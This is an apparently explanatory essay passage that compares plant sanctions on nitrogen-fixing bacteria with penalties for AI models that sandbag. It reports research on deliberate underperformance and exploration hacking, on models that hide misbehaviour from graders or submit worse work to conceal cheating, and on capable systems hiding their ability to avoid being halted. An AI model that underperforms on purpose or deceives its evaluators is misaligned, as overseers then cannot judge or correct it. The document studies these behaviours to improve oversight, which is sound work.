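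To make these changes, an evaluator needs a few examples of the model answering honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged examples were enough for Le and colleagues. The honest answers could be about a safe subject even when the model was hiding knowledge of a dangerous one, but the examples had to involve the same kind of sandbagging. If a model never answers honestly, the evaluator has no such examples and again lacks a reference performance.

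### Does more computation mean more effort?

Biologists can sometimes measure what a partner keeps for itself, such as the PHB in the mediocre bean bacteria. The nearest equivalent in a language model may be the computation it saves by stopping early. Researchers usually estimate this by counting the tokens in the model's reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls the token count a coarse but still standard proxy.

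A model can sandbag without saving any computation. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar went through the items one by one and answered 8. With the password, it went through the list in much the same way and answered 11, which was correct. Counting tokens would have been little help in telling which answer was its best.

Longer answers don't tend to be better either. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of open reasoning models on four sets of maths and science problems. Longer answers were less accurate in 29 of the 32 combinations, with an average correlation of −0.59 between length and accuracy. Hard questions may explain part of this, because a model can write a lot about a problem and still fail to solve it. The three exceptions all came from the larger of two GPT-OSS models at its lowest effort setting, where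 extra reasoning may have been more useful, though the smaller model showed no such pattern.

The same researchers propose an internal measure instead. A model refines its prediction of each token from layer to layer, and easy predictions settle early. They count the tokens whose predictions settle only in roughly the last 15% of layers:

$$\text{deep-thinking ratio} = \frac{\text{tokens that settle late}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

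In a model with 36 layers, a token counts towards the ratio if its prediction settles at layer 31 or later. A higher ratio went with higher accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations. This shows that the ratio predicts accuracy, but not that it measures effort. A sandbagging model might also think hard about which wrong answer to give, and the experiment included no such models.

The length of a model's reasoning may depend more on how familiar a problem is than on how hard it is. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that reasoning length on mazes depended on how closely the maze resembled the training examples, not on how much computation it took to solve.

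Models also keep writing after they have settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on easier questions, a probe could predict the final answer from the beginning of the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped models' reasoning once the answer had settled, which shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. A model that writes half as much as another may therefore be doing just as much useful work.

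Many services now let users choose a model's effort setting, which changes how much computation it uses. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, describe this effort as a credence good, meaning buyers can't tell how much they needed even after seeing the result. They ran eight models on the same tasks at different settings.

Models often solved more tasks at higher effort settings, but not always. On Terminal-Bench, where agents complete tasks by typing commands, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at the "high" setting and 73 at the next setting up, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at "high". The models attempted each task only once per setting, and in a further test such reversals were about as common as chance would produce, so they are poor evidence that extra effort does harm. For the same reason, one failure on a task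 that a model has solved before is weak evidence that the model is holding back.

Extra computation was often wasted. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, a higher setting could cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at the "low" setting, so it cost about 4.6 times as much with reasoning off, which is supposed to be the lower-effort setting.

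### What a work log shows

A log of an agent's actions can show how it reached a result. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether agents can fix faults in real software, but the original version left some of the correct fixes in the software's saved history. Logs showed that GPT-5.6 Sol read the correct fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at a much higher setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the higher setting fell from 77% to 59%. Someone who saw only the original scores could have mistaken looking up answers for better problem-solving.

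Logs are less useful for judging how diligent an agent was. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both low and high effort, it performed about twice as many checking steps at high effort (12.3 compared with 6.6). In its highest-effort run on another task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the official test. Its low-effort run passed, so a principal who rewarded visible checking would have favoured the failed run.

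Holmström's informativeness principle implies that even a noisy log or token count could improve a contract if it revealed something about effort. But an AI user often gets this information from the company that benefits from it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that when services charge for reasoning their customers can't see, the number of tokens billed need not correspond to useful computation. *Token Inflation* (2026) concludes that greater transparency can't guarantee an accurate count while the provider controls the evidence.

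Buyers can sometimes manage without knowing how much effort a task needs. Sun and colleagues tested a rule in which the user starts at the lowest effort setting, checks the result and raises the setting only after a failure. On every model and benchmark, the rule solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. It requires a reliable way to check the result, which open-ended work often lacks.

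## What does a penalty change in an AI system, and can it teach concealment?

Raising the effort setting after a failure improves the next attempt but does not change the model. People who penalise poor work usually want the model itself to stop holding back. A penalty can achieve this through selection, which makes some behaviours or variants more common, or through deterrence, which changes what an agent does because it foresees the penalty. Both can reduce low effort, but they can also favour models that are better at hiding it.

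### Selection and deterrence

Sanctions on rhizobia work by selection alone, because bacteria can't foresee them. Deterrence requires an agent that expects to face the penalty and cares about the loss. An AI system may or may not meet these conditions, so the same penalty can work by selection, deterrence or both.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a mathematical study of how selection shapes AI agents, gives three examples of selection that need no foresight. A training program keeps the copies of a model that earned a reward and drops the rest. A customer gives the next job to the copy that finished the last one. A platform cuts off a copy that breaks a rule. The table extends this to five common measures, and most of its entries are inferences.

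| Measure | What it selects | What it could deter |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reward in training | Kinds of attempt within one model | A model that knows someone is scoring its attempts |
| Retraining after poor work | Kinds of attempt within a model already in use | A model that wants to stay as it is |
| Retirement | Whole models | A model that wants to keep running |
| Loss of users | Whole models, since fewer copies run | Mainly the company that sells the model |
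| Loss of permissions | Nothing, unless someone also retrains or replaces the agent | An agent that wants the same access later |

Retirement and loss of users are the penalties most like what happens to bacteria under host sanctions. A better strain replaces a failing one without anyone choosing it, but a developer decides what replaces a retired model and may reproduce the fault by training the successor in the same way.

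Removing permissions also limits damage, whatever the agent's motives. Criminologists call this incapacitation. An agent without email access can't send careless emails, but it may be just as careless with the tools it still has.

The effect of retraining can wear off. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and following a rule, and that learns from how often each choice has earned a reward. If following the rule earned 90 of its 100 past rewards, the agent breaks the rule 10% of the time. Another 80 rounds in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks would raise this to 50%. With 1,000 past rewards in the same proportions, it would take 800 rounds. Their tests used only small neural networks and looked at rule-following, not effort. Still, if the same happens in large models, later training that rewards speed could undo the effect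 of an earlier penalty for careless work.

### Attempts that compete inside one model

Lowering the reward in training is the measure most like natural selection, although the competitors are attempts and not organisms. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat each attempt as a member of a population. This leads them to an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution:

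$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

$T$ is the average level of some trait, $s$ is how much of the trait an attempt shows, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that attempt. The covariance is the effect of selection. The last term is the effect of changes in how much of the trait the same attempt shows, and it is zero for any trait that can be read directly from the attempt.

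Suppose a model makes a full effort in 20% of its attempts, and a training step doubles the probability of each of these. Then $\omega$ is 2 for these attempts and 0.75 for the rest, the covariance is 0.2, and the share of full-effort attempts rises to 40%. If no attempt shows full effort, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero.

Soubki and colleagues checked both points in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that the reward ignored became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no answer had the trait, it could not spread. In a small language model learning arithmetic, the reward depended only on whether the answers were correct, but the equation also closely tracked how far a user's wrong hints swayed the answers. A penalty on low scores may therefore change traits that the developer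 never meant to penalise.

### Good work that a model never attempts

A widely used training method called GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. It gives each attempt $i$ a value called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of eight attempts earns 1 for succeeding and the others earn 0, the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so training shifts the model towards the success. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than average, so the rewards provide no training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, notes that the same is true when every attempt succeeds.

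If a model makes a good attempt one time in ten, 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one good attempt. At one time in a thousand, only 0.8% of groups will, and a model that never makes a good attempt gives the method nothing to reinforce. A harsher penalty for failure doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because they all receive the same penalty.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same limit in a full-scale training effort. It uses an equation like those used in population genetics to predict how behaviours spread, based on how common they are at the start and how much reward they earn. The predictions cover 318 training runs, including how changes to the reward suppress misbehaviour. But reward rises only while attempts differ in quality, and it levels off at what the model can already achieve in several tries.

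Plants can get around this limit because new strains of bacteria keep arriving from the soil. A pea whose nodules all fail can form more and may pick up better bacteria. Training on reward has no equivalent source, but the developer can supply examples of good work.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied models that exploit the limit. They trained several models to underperform on certain tasks, then rewarded good performance on those tasks. Some models recovered, but others stayed near their low scores while continuing to learn in settings where they were not holding back. Training on examples of good work quickly restored performance, because the examples supplied the good work that the models had avoided producing. The sandbagging models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also recovered after seeing a single worked solution.

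These models resisted training because Jang and colleagues had trained them to underperform, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such resistance. Another AI model could tell them apart from weaker models by reading their output. Some leading models did reason about limiting what they tried when given enough information about their own training. The models did this more often when they came across the information in their environment than when the prompt stated it. According to Jang and colleagues, such models can devise a strategy but are less inclined to carry it out.

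### How a grader's mistakes can favour concealment

So far, the grader has rewarded only good work. Real graders make mistakes, and training can then make concealment more common even if the model does no planning. Suppose a model makes three kinds of attempt (the numbers are invented). A full effort earns a reward 50% of the time. A low effort that the model leaves visible earns a reward 20% of the time. A low effort that it hides, for example by reporting checks it never ran, convinces the grader and earns a reward 80% of the time. In each round of training, each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to how often it earns a reward.

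| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 40% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Low effort, visible | 50% | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| Low effort, concealed | 10% | 21% | 35% | 61% |
| Attempts that earn a reward | 38% | 48% | 57% | 68% |

The penalty seems to work at first, as visible low effort almost disappears and full effort becomes more common. But concealed low effort spreads the whole time and eventually displaces full effort, while the average reward keeps rising. A developer who saw only the rewards would have no reason to stop. With a better grader that rewarded concealed low effort only 10% of the time, full effort would take over instead.

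Brennan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. When the pressure was strong enough, the models concealed the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. The experiment concerned misbehaviour in general, but a penalty for written plans to underperform could well have the same effect. It could also remove the evidence that evaluators use to tell deliberate failures from honest ones.

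A model may also lower its score to hide cheating rather than to avoid work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This single case does not show whether an earlier penalty taught the model to do this.

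### Models that learn to please the grader

Two models may both work hard in training, one because its users need good work and the other because the grader rewards it. They would get the same scores, so training could not favour one over the other. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that very different motives can produce the behaviour that training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* names three families: AIs that want to be deployed, AIs that want what deployment would let them do, and AIs whose mix of other motives happens to produce the same behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that models that behave identically in training can still behave very differently once people use them.

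Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to distinguish a model that tries to please its grader from one that tries to serve users or developers. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although using it was the way to finish a coding task. If a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, the two copies should act differently.

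Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar change. Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. The results changed little when the conflict did not involve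 the grader.

Two results give good reason to think the method measures what it is meant to. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a particular party, it usually identified that party. It also found a stronger tendency to please the grader in models Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

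The rise during o3's training was clear on two of the four main coding tests but mixed on the other two. These versions also had no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment therefore shows that reward can teach a model to follow its grader, but not how strongly released models do so.

If a developer penalises such a model for a dishonest answer, it may learn only that the grader in that situation rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that training might change only the model's beliefs about what earns a reward. They did not test effort, but the same concern applies to it. A model that loses reward for careless code might become careful in general, or only where it expects someone to check, and its results on checked work would improve in both cases.

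*Physics of RL*, a simple mathematical model, suggests that penalising carelessness in a wider range of tasks could make matters worse, because more varied training makes an AI model more likely to learn to reason about reward. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task, whereas a habit suited to one task may be useless in another. This is only a hypothesis, but it gives developers a reason to test what a model learned from a penalty as well as whether its score went up.

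### When penalties stop less cooperative variants from spreading

In biology, a mutualism is a relationship that benefits both species. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether humans and AI could sustain one merely because they need each other. Mohseni argues that an AI with no concern for humans will leave them as well off as before only while they have leverage over it. That leverage could come from supplying something the AI needs or from being able to penalise it, much as a legume can withhold carbon from its bacteria.

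In the model, let $x_h$ be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before AI. Let $d$ be the share of its output that the AI would lose without human help, and $\gamma$ the share that humans could destroy if the two sides fell out. Humans can stay above their old level only if:

$$x_h < d + \gamma$$

Suppose humans need a third of all resources. An AI that would lose half its output without them could gain from leaving them that much. An AI that would lose only a fifth could gain only if humans could also destroy more than another 13% of its output. Mohseni expects both the AI's dependence on humans and their ability to destroy its output to weaken as AI becomes more capable, so that humans would have to rely on the AI caring about them, which Mohseni calls alignment.

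Selection could then erode alignment. In Mohseni's model, the more resources an AI variant holds on to, the faster it spreads. Aligned variants give up a share $x$ to humans, while misaligned ones give up nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability $q$ and remove a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including retirement by a developer or desertion by customers. Misaligned variants spread if:

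$$\sigma q < x$$

For example, let $x$ be 0.2 and $\sigma$ be 0.5. An aligned variant keeps 0.8 of its resources. If monitors detect 60% of misaligned variants, a misaligned variant keeps 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 on average, so it grows more slowly than the aligned variant and dies out. If they detect only 30%, it keeps 0.85 and spreads.

The result can also depend on how many misaligned variants there already are. AI systems may monitor one another, and misaligned monitors may not report their own kind. If the monitors come from the same population and detect 60% when all of them are aligned, the figures become:

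| Misaligned share of the population | Detection rate | Resources a misaligned variant keeps | What happens to misaligned variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 0.76 | They die out |
| One third | 40% | 0.80 | Their share stays the same |
| 40% | 36% | 0.82 | They take over |

The tipping point is therefore one third. Below it, the penalties remove misaligned variants, and above it the same penalties fail.

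Mohseni's monitors never penalise an aligned variant by mistake. Such mistakes would be unfair, and they would also weaken selection for aligned variants. In the example with 60% detection and outside monitors, misaligned variants would start to spread if the monitors wrongly penalised more than 25% of aligned ones.

The model concerns resources that variants keep, so applying it to effort is an inference. A hard-working variant would give up 20% of its resources, and a shirking variant would save them. The condition then resembles the one in the simple legume model, where a plant had to cut a strain's carbon by more than the strain saved. But bacteria can turn saved carbon directly into descendants, whereas an AI model does not make more copies of itself by using fewer tokens. Saving computation helps a model spread only indirectly, for example if its provider cuts prices and attracts more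 customers, and customers who notice the poorer work may leave.

How quickly variants replace one another also matters. Mohseni simulated AI that became steadily more capable, less dependent on humans and harder to monitor. Humans fell below their old level of welfare about 75% of the way through the simulation when the mix of variants was fixed, but 29% of the way through when selection among variants was fast. These figures depend on illustrative values Mohseni chose, but detection that was good enough at the start did not remain so.

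### Why well-meaning systems might hide their ability

Sanctions in that model fall on misaligned variants. Evaluators may instead halt an AI because it is highly capable, which gives capable systems a reason to seem weak. According to Mohseni, both aligned and misaligned systems can have this reason.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quarter of AI systems are highly capable and that 30% of these are misaligned. Letting a weak system continue is worth 1 to humans, an aligned capable system 2, and a misaligned capable system −10. If people know only that a system is capable, its expected value to them is:

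$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-10) = -1.6$$

The evaluators should therefore halt a capable system. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to the system, that hiding its ability reduces that payoff by 1, and that evaluators catch 20% of the systems that hide. A capable system that shows its ability is halted and gets nothing, while one that hides gets 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average. Aligned systems face the same choice, so they hide too.

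As a result, 95% of all systems appear weak, and about one in five of those is highly capable. If evaluators catch a system hiding its capability, the chance that it is misaligned is still 30%, the same as for any other capable system, because every capable system has a reason to hide.

The result depends on several conditions:

- Ability and alignment are unrelated, so capable systems are no more or less likely to be aligned.
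- People would halt any system that they knew to be highly capable.
- Highly capable systems are not too common. With these numbers, they can make up at most about 44% of systems, because otherwise people would also want to halt systems that appear weak.
- Hiding costs less than the system can expect to gain from it, which here is 8.
- Each type of system always makes the same choice, and everyone acts on correct beliefs about the others.

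Aligned systems in the model also have no special objection to deceiving evaluators. If honesty mattered enough to them, they would show their ability even if that led to a halt, and concealment could again be a sign of misalignment. Developers try to train AI systems to be honest in this way, so the result may not apply where that training has worked.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arithmetic scores collapsed when a high score could lead to limits on its abilities, which is consistent with the prediction that such rules encourage hiding. The scores do not test whether aligned and misaligned systems hide equally often, because researchers would need to know which systems were aligned.

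### The machine shop

Factory workers have long faced a milder version of this problem. If an employer raises the target after a good month, workers have a reason to produce less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the tool that turns in only one direction.

Suppose a worker receives a bonus of 5 for every item above a target, and each item takes effort worth 2 to the worker, so an extra item leaves the worker 3 better off. But if that item also raises next month's target by one, a worker who would have beaten that target loses a bonus of 5 next month. The worker does better by stopping at the target, although both the worker and the employer might prefer higher output at a fixed rate.

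The sociologist Donald Roy described how this worked in a 1952 study. He had spent eleven months in 1944 and 1945 as a drill operator in an American machine shop that paid by the piece. On well-paid jobs, workers stopped at about $1.25 an hour because they expected management to cut the rate if they earned more. On badly paid jobs, where they could not earn a worthwhile bonus, they made little effort and settled for the guaranteed hourly wage. Managers who saw only the output could easily have mistaken either kind of restraint for the best the workers could do.

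Roy's colleagues warned him not to exceed the informal limit, so restraint was normal and revealed little about a worker's character. Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that hide their ability. In both cases, whoever sees a good result later uses it to set worse terms, so anyone who expects this has a reason to hold back. The worker loses some pay or leisure after a good result, whereas the AI system stops operating altogether.

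The comparison also requires an agent that cares about future terms. Roy's workers expected to return the next day. An AI agent may keep no memory from one job to the next, and developers may replace it before any new target applies. It could still hold back if training had given it a lasting preference for avoiding harder targets or retirement. A company that sells AI agents has a more ordinary reason to hold back, because an unusually good month could lead its customers to demand more in the next contract.

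### Targets and halting rules that reward honesty less harshly

A stable target removes the ratchet. If an employer promises not to change the piece rate for a year, each extra item that year brings a net gain of 3. The employer pays more for jobs that turn out to be easy, and has to resist cutting the rate early. The promise also does little to encourage effort near the end of the year, when workers expect a new target. A longer period therefore encourages more effort, but leaves a mistaken rate in force for longer.

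An employer can instead base a worker's target on what others achieve, so that a good month does little to raise the worker's own. This fails if the whole group agrees to hold back, as Roy's colleagues did. It may work even less well for AI agents, because copies of one model tend to behave alike without any agreement. Comparing models from different companies would help, unless the models all have the same reason to hold back.

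Better grading addresses the concealment that imperfect graders reward. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen propose peer prediction for when no strong grader is available. Such methods score an answer by how well it helps predict other participants' answers, so informative answers can score higher even if nobody knows the right one. They work best when participants don't coordinate, and models that all made the same deliberate mistakes could still distort the scores.

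Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that misaligned variants can't weaken detection as they spread. One way would be to use another company's model. Mohseni also warns against halting rules that depend only on capability. In the earlier example, evaluators who kept such a rule could prevent hiding only by catching more than 90% of attempts or by adding a penalty of more than 35 for being caught. That penalty is over three times what continuing is worth to the system.

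A rule that also considered alignment would change the incentives. Suppose evaluators investigate every system that shows high ability, and allow 80% of aligned systems and 20% of misaligned ones to continue. They halt any system they catch hiding its ability. Hiding then has an expected payoff of 7 for both kinds of system, while showing ability yields 8 for an aligned system and 2 for a misaligned one. Only misaligned systems would gain by hiding, so concealment would be strong evidence of misalignment, which it was not under the simpler rule.

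This solution needs an alignment test that misaligned systems usually fail. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model that has learned to please graders may pass by giving the answers it predicts they want. If 75% of misaligned systems passed the test, misaligned systems would also do better by showing their ability than by hiding it, and evaluators would let most of them through.

Some precautions don't have to depend on test scores. A developer could apply the same security measures to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. This would restrict some weak models unnecessarily, but no model could escape the measures by answering badly on tests.

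## Which shortfalls escape a penalty tied to results?

A poor result leads to a penalty only if someone notices it, traces it to a partner and is able to act. A shortfall can therefore escape a penalty in four ways. Several partners may produce one result together, so nobody can tell whose part was bad. All the partners may fall short by the same amount. The fault may lie in something nobody measures. Or the enforcer may be too busy, or too dependent on the partner, to respond.

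### One result from several partners

A nodule usually grows from a single bacterium, but two strains sometimes enter together. They then occupy separate patches of the nodule, with only one strain in each plant cell. A strain that fixes no nitrogen might therefore live off the nitrogen its neighbour supplies, which biologists call piggybacking.

In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They gave peas a fixing strain and a non-fixing mutant of it, each marked with a different fluorescent colour, and counted the bacteria in the nodules after four weeks. They also measured the size of the bacteria that can still reproduce, because starving bacteria shrink.

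| Nodule | Bacteroids (the nitrogen-fixing form) | Size of reproductive bacteria | Number of reproductive bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing strain only | Most | Large | Lower |
| Both strains | In between | Small | Lower |
| Non-fixing strain only | Fewest | Small | Highest |

The peas penalised mixed nodules, which held both a fixing and a non-fixing strain, though less than nodules that fixed no nitrogen. Inside 21 mixed nodules, the two strains had similar numbers of bacteroids, and their reproductive bacteria were similar in size. A week later, some mixed nodules looked healthy throughout, while in others the plant cells were bursting, regardless of which strain the cells held. The plants seemed to respond to what the whole nodule supplied, so they penalised the fixing strain for the other strain's failure to fix nitrogen.

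Underwood and colleagues conclude that piggybacking is a poor strategy, because a non-fixing strain that fills much of a nodule is penalised. A strain that filled only a small part would barely lower the nodule's output, so it might escape the penalty. There is also some reason to doubt the conclusion, because in mixed nodules the non-fixing strain had more reproductive bacteria than the fixing strain did. Earlier work found that bacterial numbers in penalised nodules collapse by eight weeks, but this count was taken at four weeks, so it can't show which strain in a mixed nodule survives the collapse better.

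A larger experiment, reported in *Managing Friends and Foes*, found the opposite. In 343 mixed nodules on pest-free peas, the fixing strain filled 39% more area than the non-fixing one. The results might differ because this experiment measured area instead of counting cells, and because its non-fixing mutant could not take in the main carbon compounds that a plant feeds its bacteria. The mutant might therefore grow poorly even if the plant treated it well.

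The colours used to mark the strains could also have caused errors. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, the fixing strain seemed to fill 31% of a mixed nodule with one marker and 75% with the other, so the researchers discarded the comparison. The larger experiment swapped the colours between plants and corrected for them, so they are less likely to explain its result. Studies of *Mimosa pudica* and of two *Lotus*-like species also found that plants penalise individual cells, but a soybean study found no sign of it. Whether a mixed nodule protects a poor strain may therefore depend on the plant species.

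Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered workers who produce something together and whose individual efforts nobody can see. Border (2004), in teaching notes on that article also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why no way of dividing the proceeds among the workers can get the best level of effort from everyone.

Suppose four AI agents, each run by a different company, build one piece of software. Effort costs each company 3 and adds 4 to the software's value, so full effort produces 16. If one company holds back, the value falls to 12. Nobody knows which one it was, so deterring all four means cutting each company's pay by at least 3, or 12 in total. But if the companies divide exactly what the software earns, their combined pay falls by only 4, so at least one of them loses no more than 1 by holding back, and saves 3.

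Holmström's solution is an owner who doesn't have to pay out everything. The owner could pay each company 3.5 if the software is worth 16, and nothing otherwise. Each company then gains 0.5 by making an effort if the others do too, but has no reason to try if it expects one of them to hold back. The owner also has a reason to want one company to fail, since the owner would then keep 12 instead of 2.

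Bad luck makes collective penalties much harsher. The agent in the earlier example succeeds 90% of the time with effort and 60% without, and effort lowers its payoff by 3. Suppose a project works only if every agent's part works, and the principal penalises the whole team if the project fails.

| Agents in the team | Projects that fail although everyone tried | Smallest penalty that works, per agent | Honest agent's average loss per project |
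|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 19% | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 34% | 13.7 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 57% | 20.9 | 11.9 |

In a team of eight, an honest agent loses almost twelve times as much as it would alone. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) likewise found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only the joint output.

### Keeping partners apart

A host that can't tell its partners apart can judge only their collective performance, so selfish strains can spread. Many hosts avoid this by housing their partners separately, which Chomicki, Werner and colleagues argue in *Compartmentalization drives the evolution of symbiotic cooperation* was a key step in the evolution of cooperation. Nodules keep most strains of rhizobia apart, and the bobtail squid keeps its glowing bacteria in several small crypts, each usually founded by one cell. Root fungi are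 only partly enclosed. A plant can let an unproductive point of contact wither, but the fungus outside the root can move its resources elsewhere.

A host can also reward its partners separately. Hernández-Zepeda, Razo-Belman and Heil (2018), in *Reduced Responsiveness to Volatile Signals Creates a Modular Reward Provisioning*, compared two Mexican acacias that feed ants with nectar from their leaves. One species houses resident ants, and colonies of different quality can share a tree. The other attracts passing ants. The researchers treated three of the ten leaves on a branch with a plant hormone that signals damage. Only those three leaves produced more nectar in the species with resident ants, while all ten did in the other species. Feeding ants leaf by leaf could let a tree reward the colony that defends it, though the experiment used a hormone and did not test any lazy ants.

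Compartments may have evolved for reasons other than judging each partner, and that ability could have been a side effect. They also stop microbes from invading the rest of the host and keep rival partners from fighting. *Compartmentalization reduces conflict in multipartner plant-insect symbioses* (Chomicki, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) reports that they prevent fighting in *Squamellaria*, plants that house several species of ant in divided nesting sites.

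People who use teams of AI agents face the mixed-nodule problem when one agent plans a job, another writes the code and a third checks it. If the program fails, a log of what each agent did may help identify the cause, but it is hard to interpret. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems, had people mark the agent and step at fault, and asked AI models to do the same. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a user who penalised agents on that evidence would have picked the wrong one almost half the time.

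A more dependable fix is to give each agent a separate part that the user can test alone, so that each failure can be traced to one agent. This requires extra checking, and some work doesn't divide neatly. For example, a program can fail even when every part passes its own test.

When the work can't be divided, the user can rotate the agents. Suppose agents A and B together complete 72% of projects, A and C 54%, and B and C 48%. If a project needs both agents' parts and the two succeed or fail independently, A's own success rate is:

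$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.54}{0.48}} = 0.9$$

The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. The user can now see who brings the results down without watching any of them work, although C's low rate could still reflect low ability. The method also assumes that an agent performs equally well with every partner, which is false if a strong agent covers for a weak one.

### When everyone falls short together

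A pea plant seems to judge each nodule against its others. In 2021, Westhoek and colleagues found that peas penalised a mediocre strain when a better one was present, but spared it when the alternative fixed no nitrogen, which they called conditional sanctioning. Underwood and colleagues later found the same pattern inside the nodules. When the better strain was present, the mediocre strain's nodules held fewer bacteroids and smaller reproductive bacteria, and their cells began to lose their shape about a week earlier.

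*Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* examined how finely pea plants compare their nodules and how far that comparison extends. Thomas Underwood and Philip Poole used three versions of one strain and measured the size of each plant's largest nodules after four weeks.

| Strain | Nitrogen fixed, relative to the best | When its nodules were smaller than on plants with that strain alone |
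|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | Never |
| Middle | 67% | Beside the best strain |
| Weakest | 43% | Beside either of the others |

The middle strain behaved the same way on every plant, but it was a poor performer alongside the best strain and an acceptable one alongside the weakest.

Underwood and Poole divided each pea plant's roots between two pots to test whether peas compare only neighbouring nodules. Some plants had the best strain in one pot and the weakest in the other, and others had both strains in both pots. The weakest strain's nodules were equally small in either arrangement. A poor strain therefore can't escape the penalty by clustering in a separate part of the root system.

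A weak strain can escape the penalty by being common. When Underwood and Poole varied the mixture of strains from one part in ten to nine parts in ten, the weakest strain's nodules grew larger as its share of the nodules rose. On plants where it dominated, its nodules were nearly as large as the best strain's. The researchers suggest that such a plant can't get enough nitrogen from its few good nodules, so it has to keep feeding the poor ones.

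A simple rule produces much the same pattern. Suppose a plant compares each nodule with the average of all its nodules, where the best strain supplies 100 and the weakest 43.

| Weakest strain's share of nodules | Average supply | Weakest strain's shortfall from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.3 | 51.3 |
| 50% | 71.5 | 28.5 |
| 90% | 48.7 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 43.0 | 0 |

The plant is worst off in the last row, where it has nothing to penalise. This rule is invented, and biologists don't yet know how a pea makes the comparison. They have considered a mechanism that needs no comparison, in which a nodule that fixes more nitrogen burns more carbon and so draws more in. The soybeans in argon are evidence against this, because their nodules suffered even though the bacteria could keep burning carbon without supplying nitrogen.

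Underwood and Poole think this escape route may explain why poor strains persist in the wild, and even why some plant lineages have lost their nodules. Their data fit the first suggestion better than the second. Even where the weakest strain dominated, its nodules stayed somewhat smaller than the best strain's, so fixing more nitrogen was still an advantage, though a smaller one. They measured nodules over four weeks and did not follow the bacteria into the next generation.

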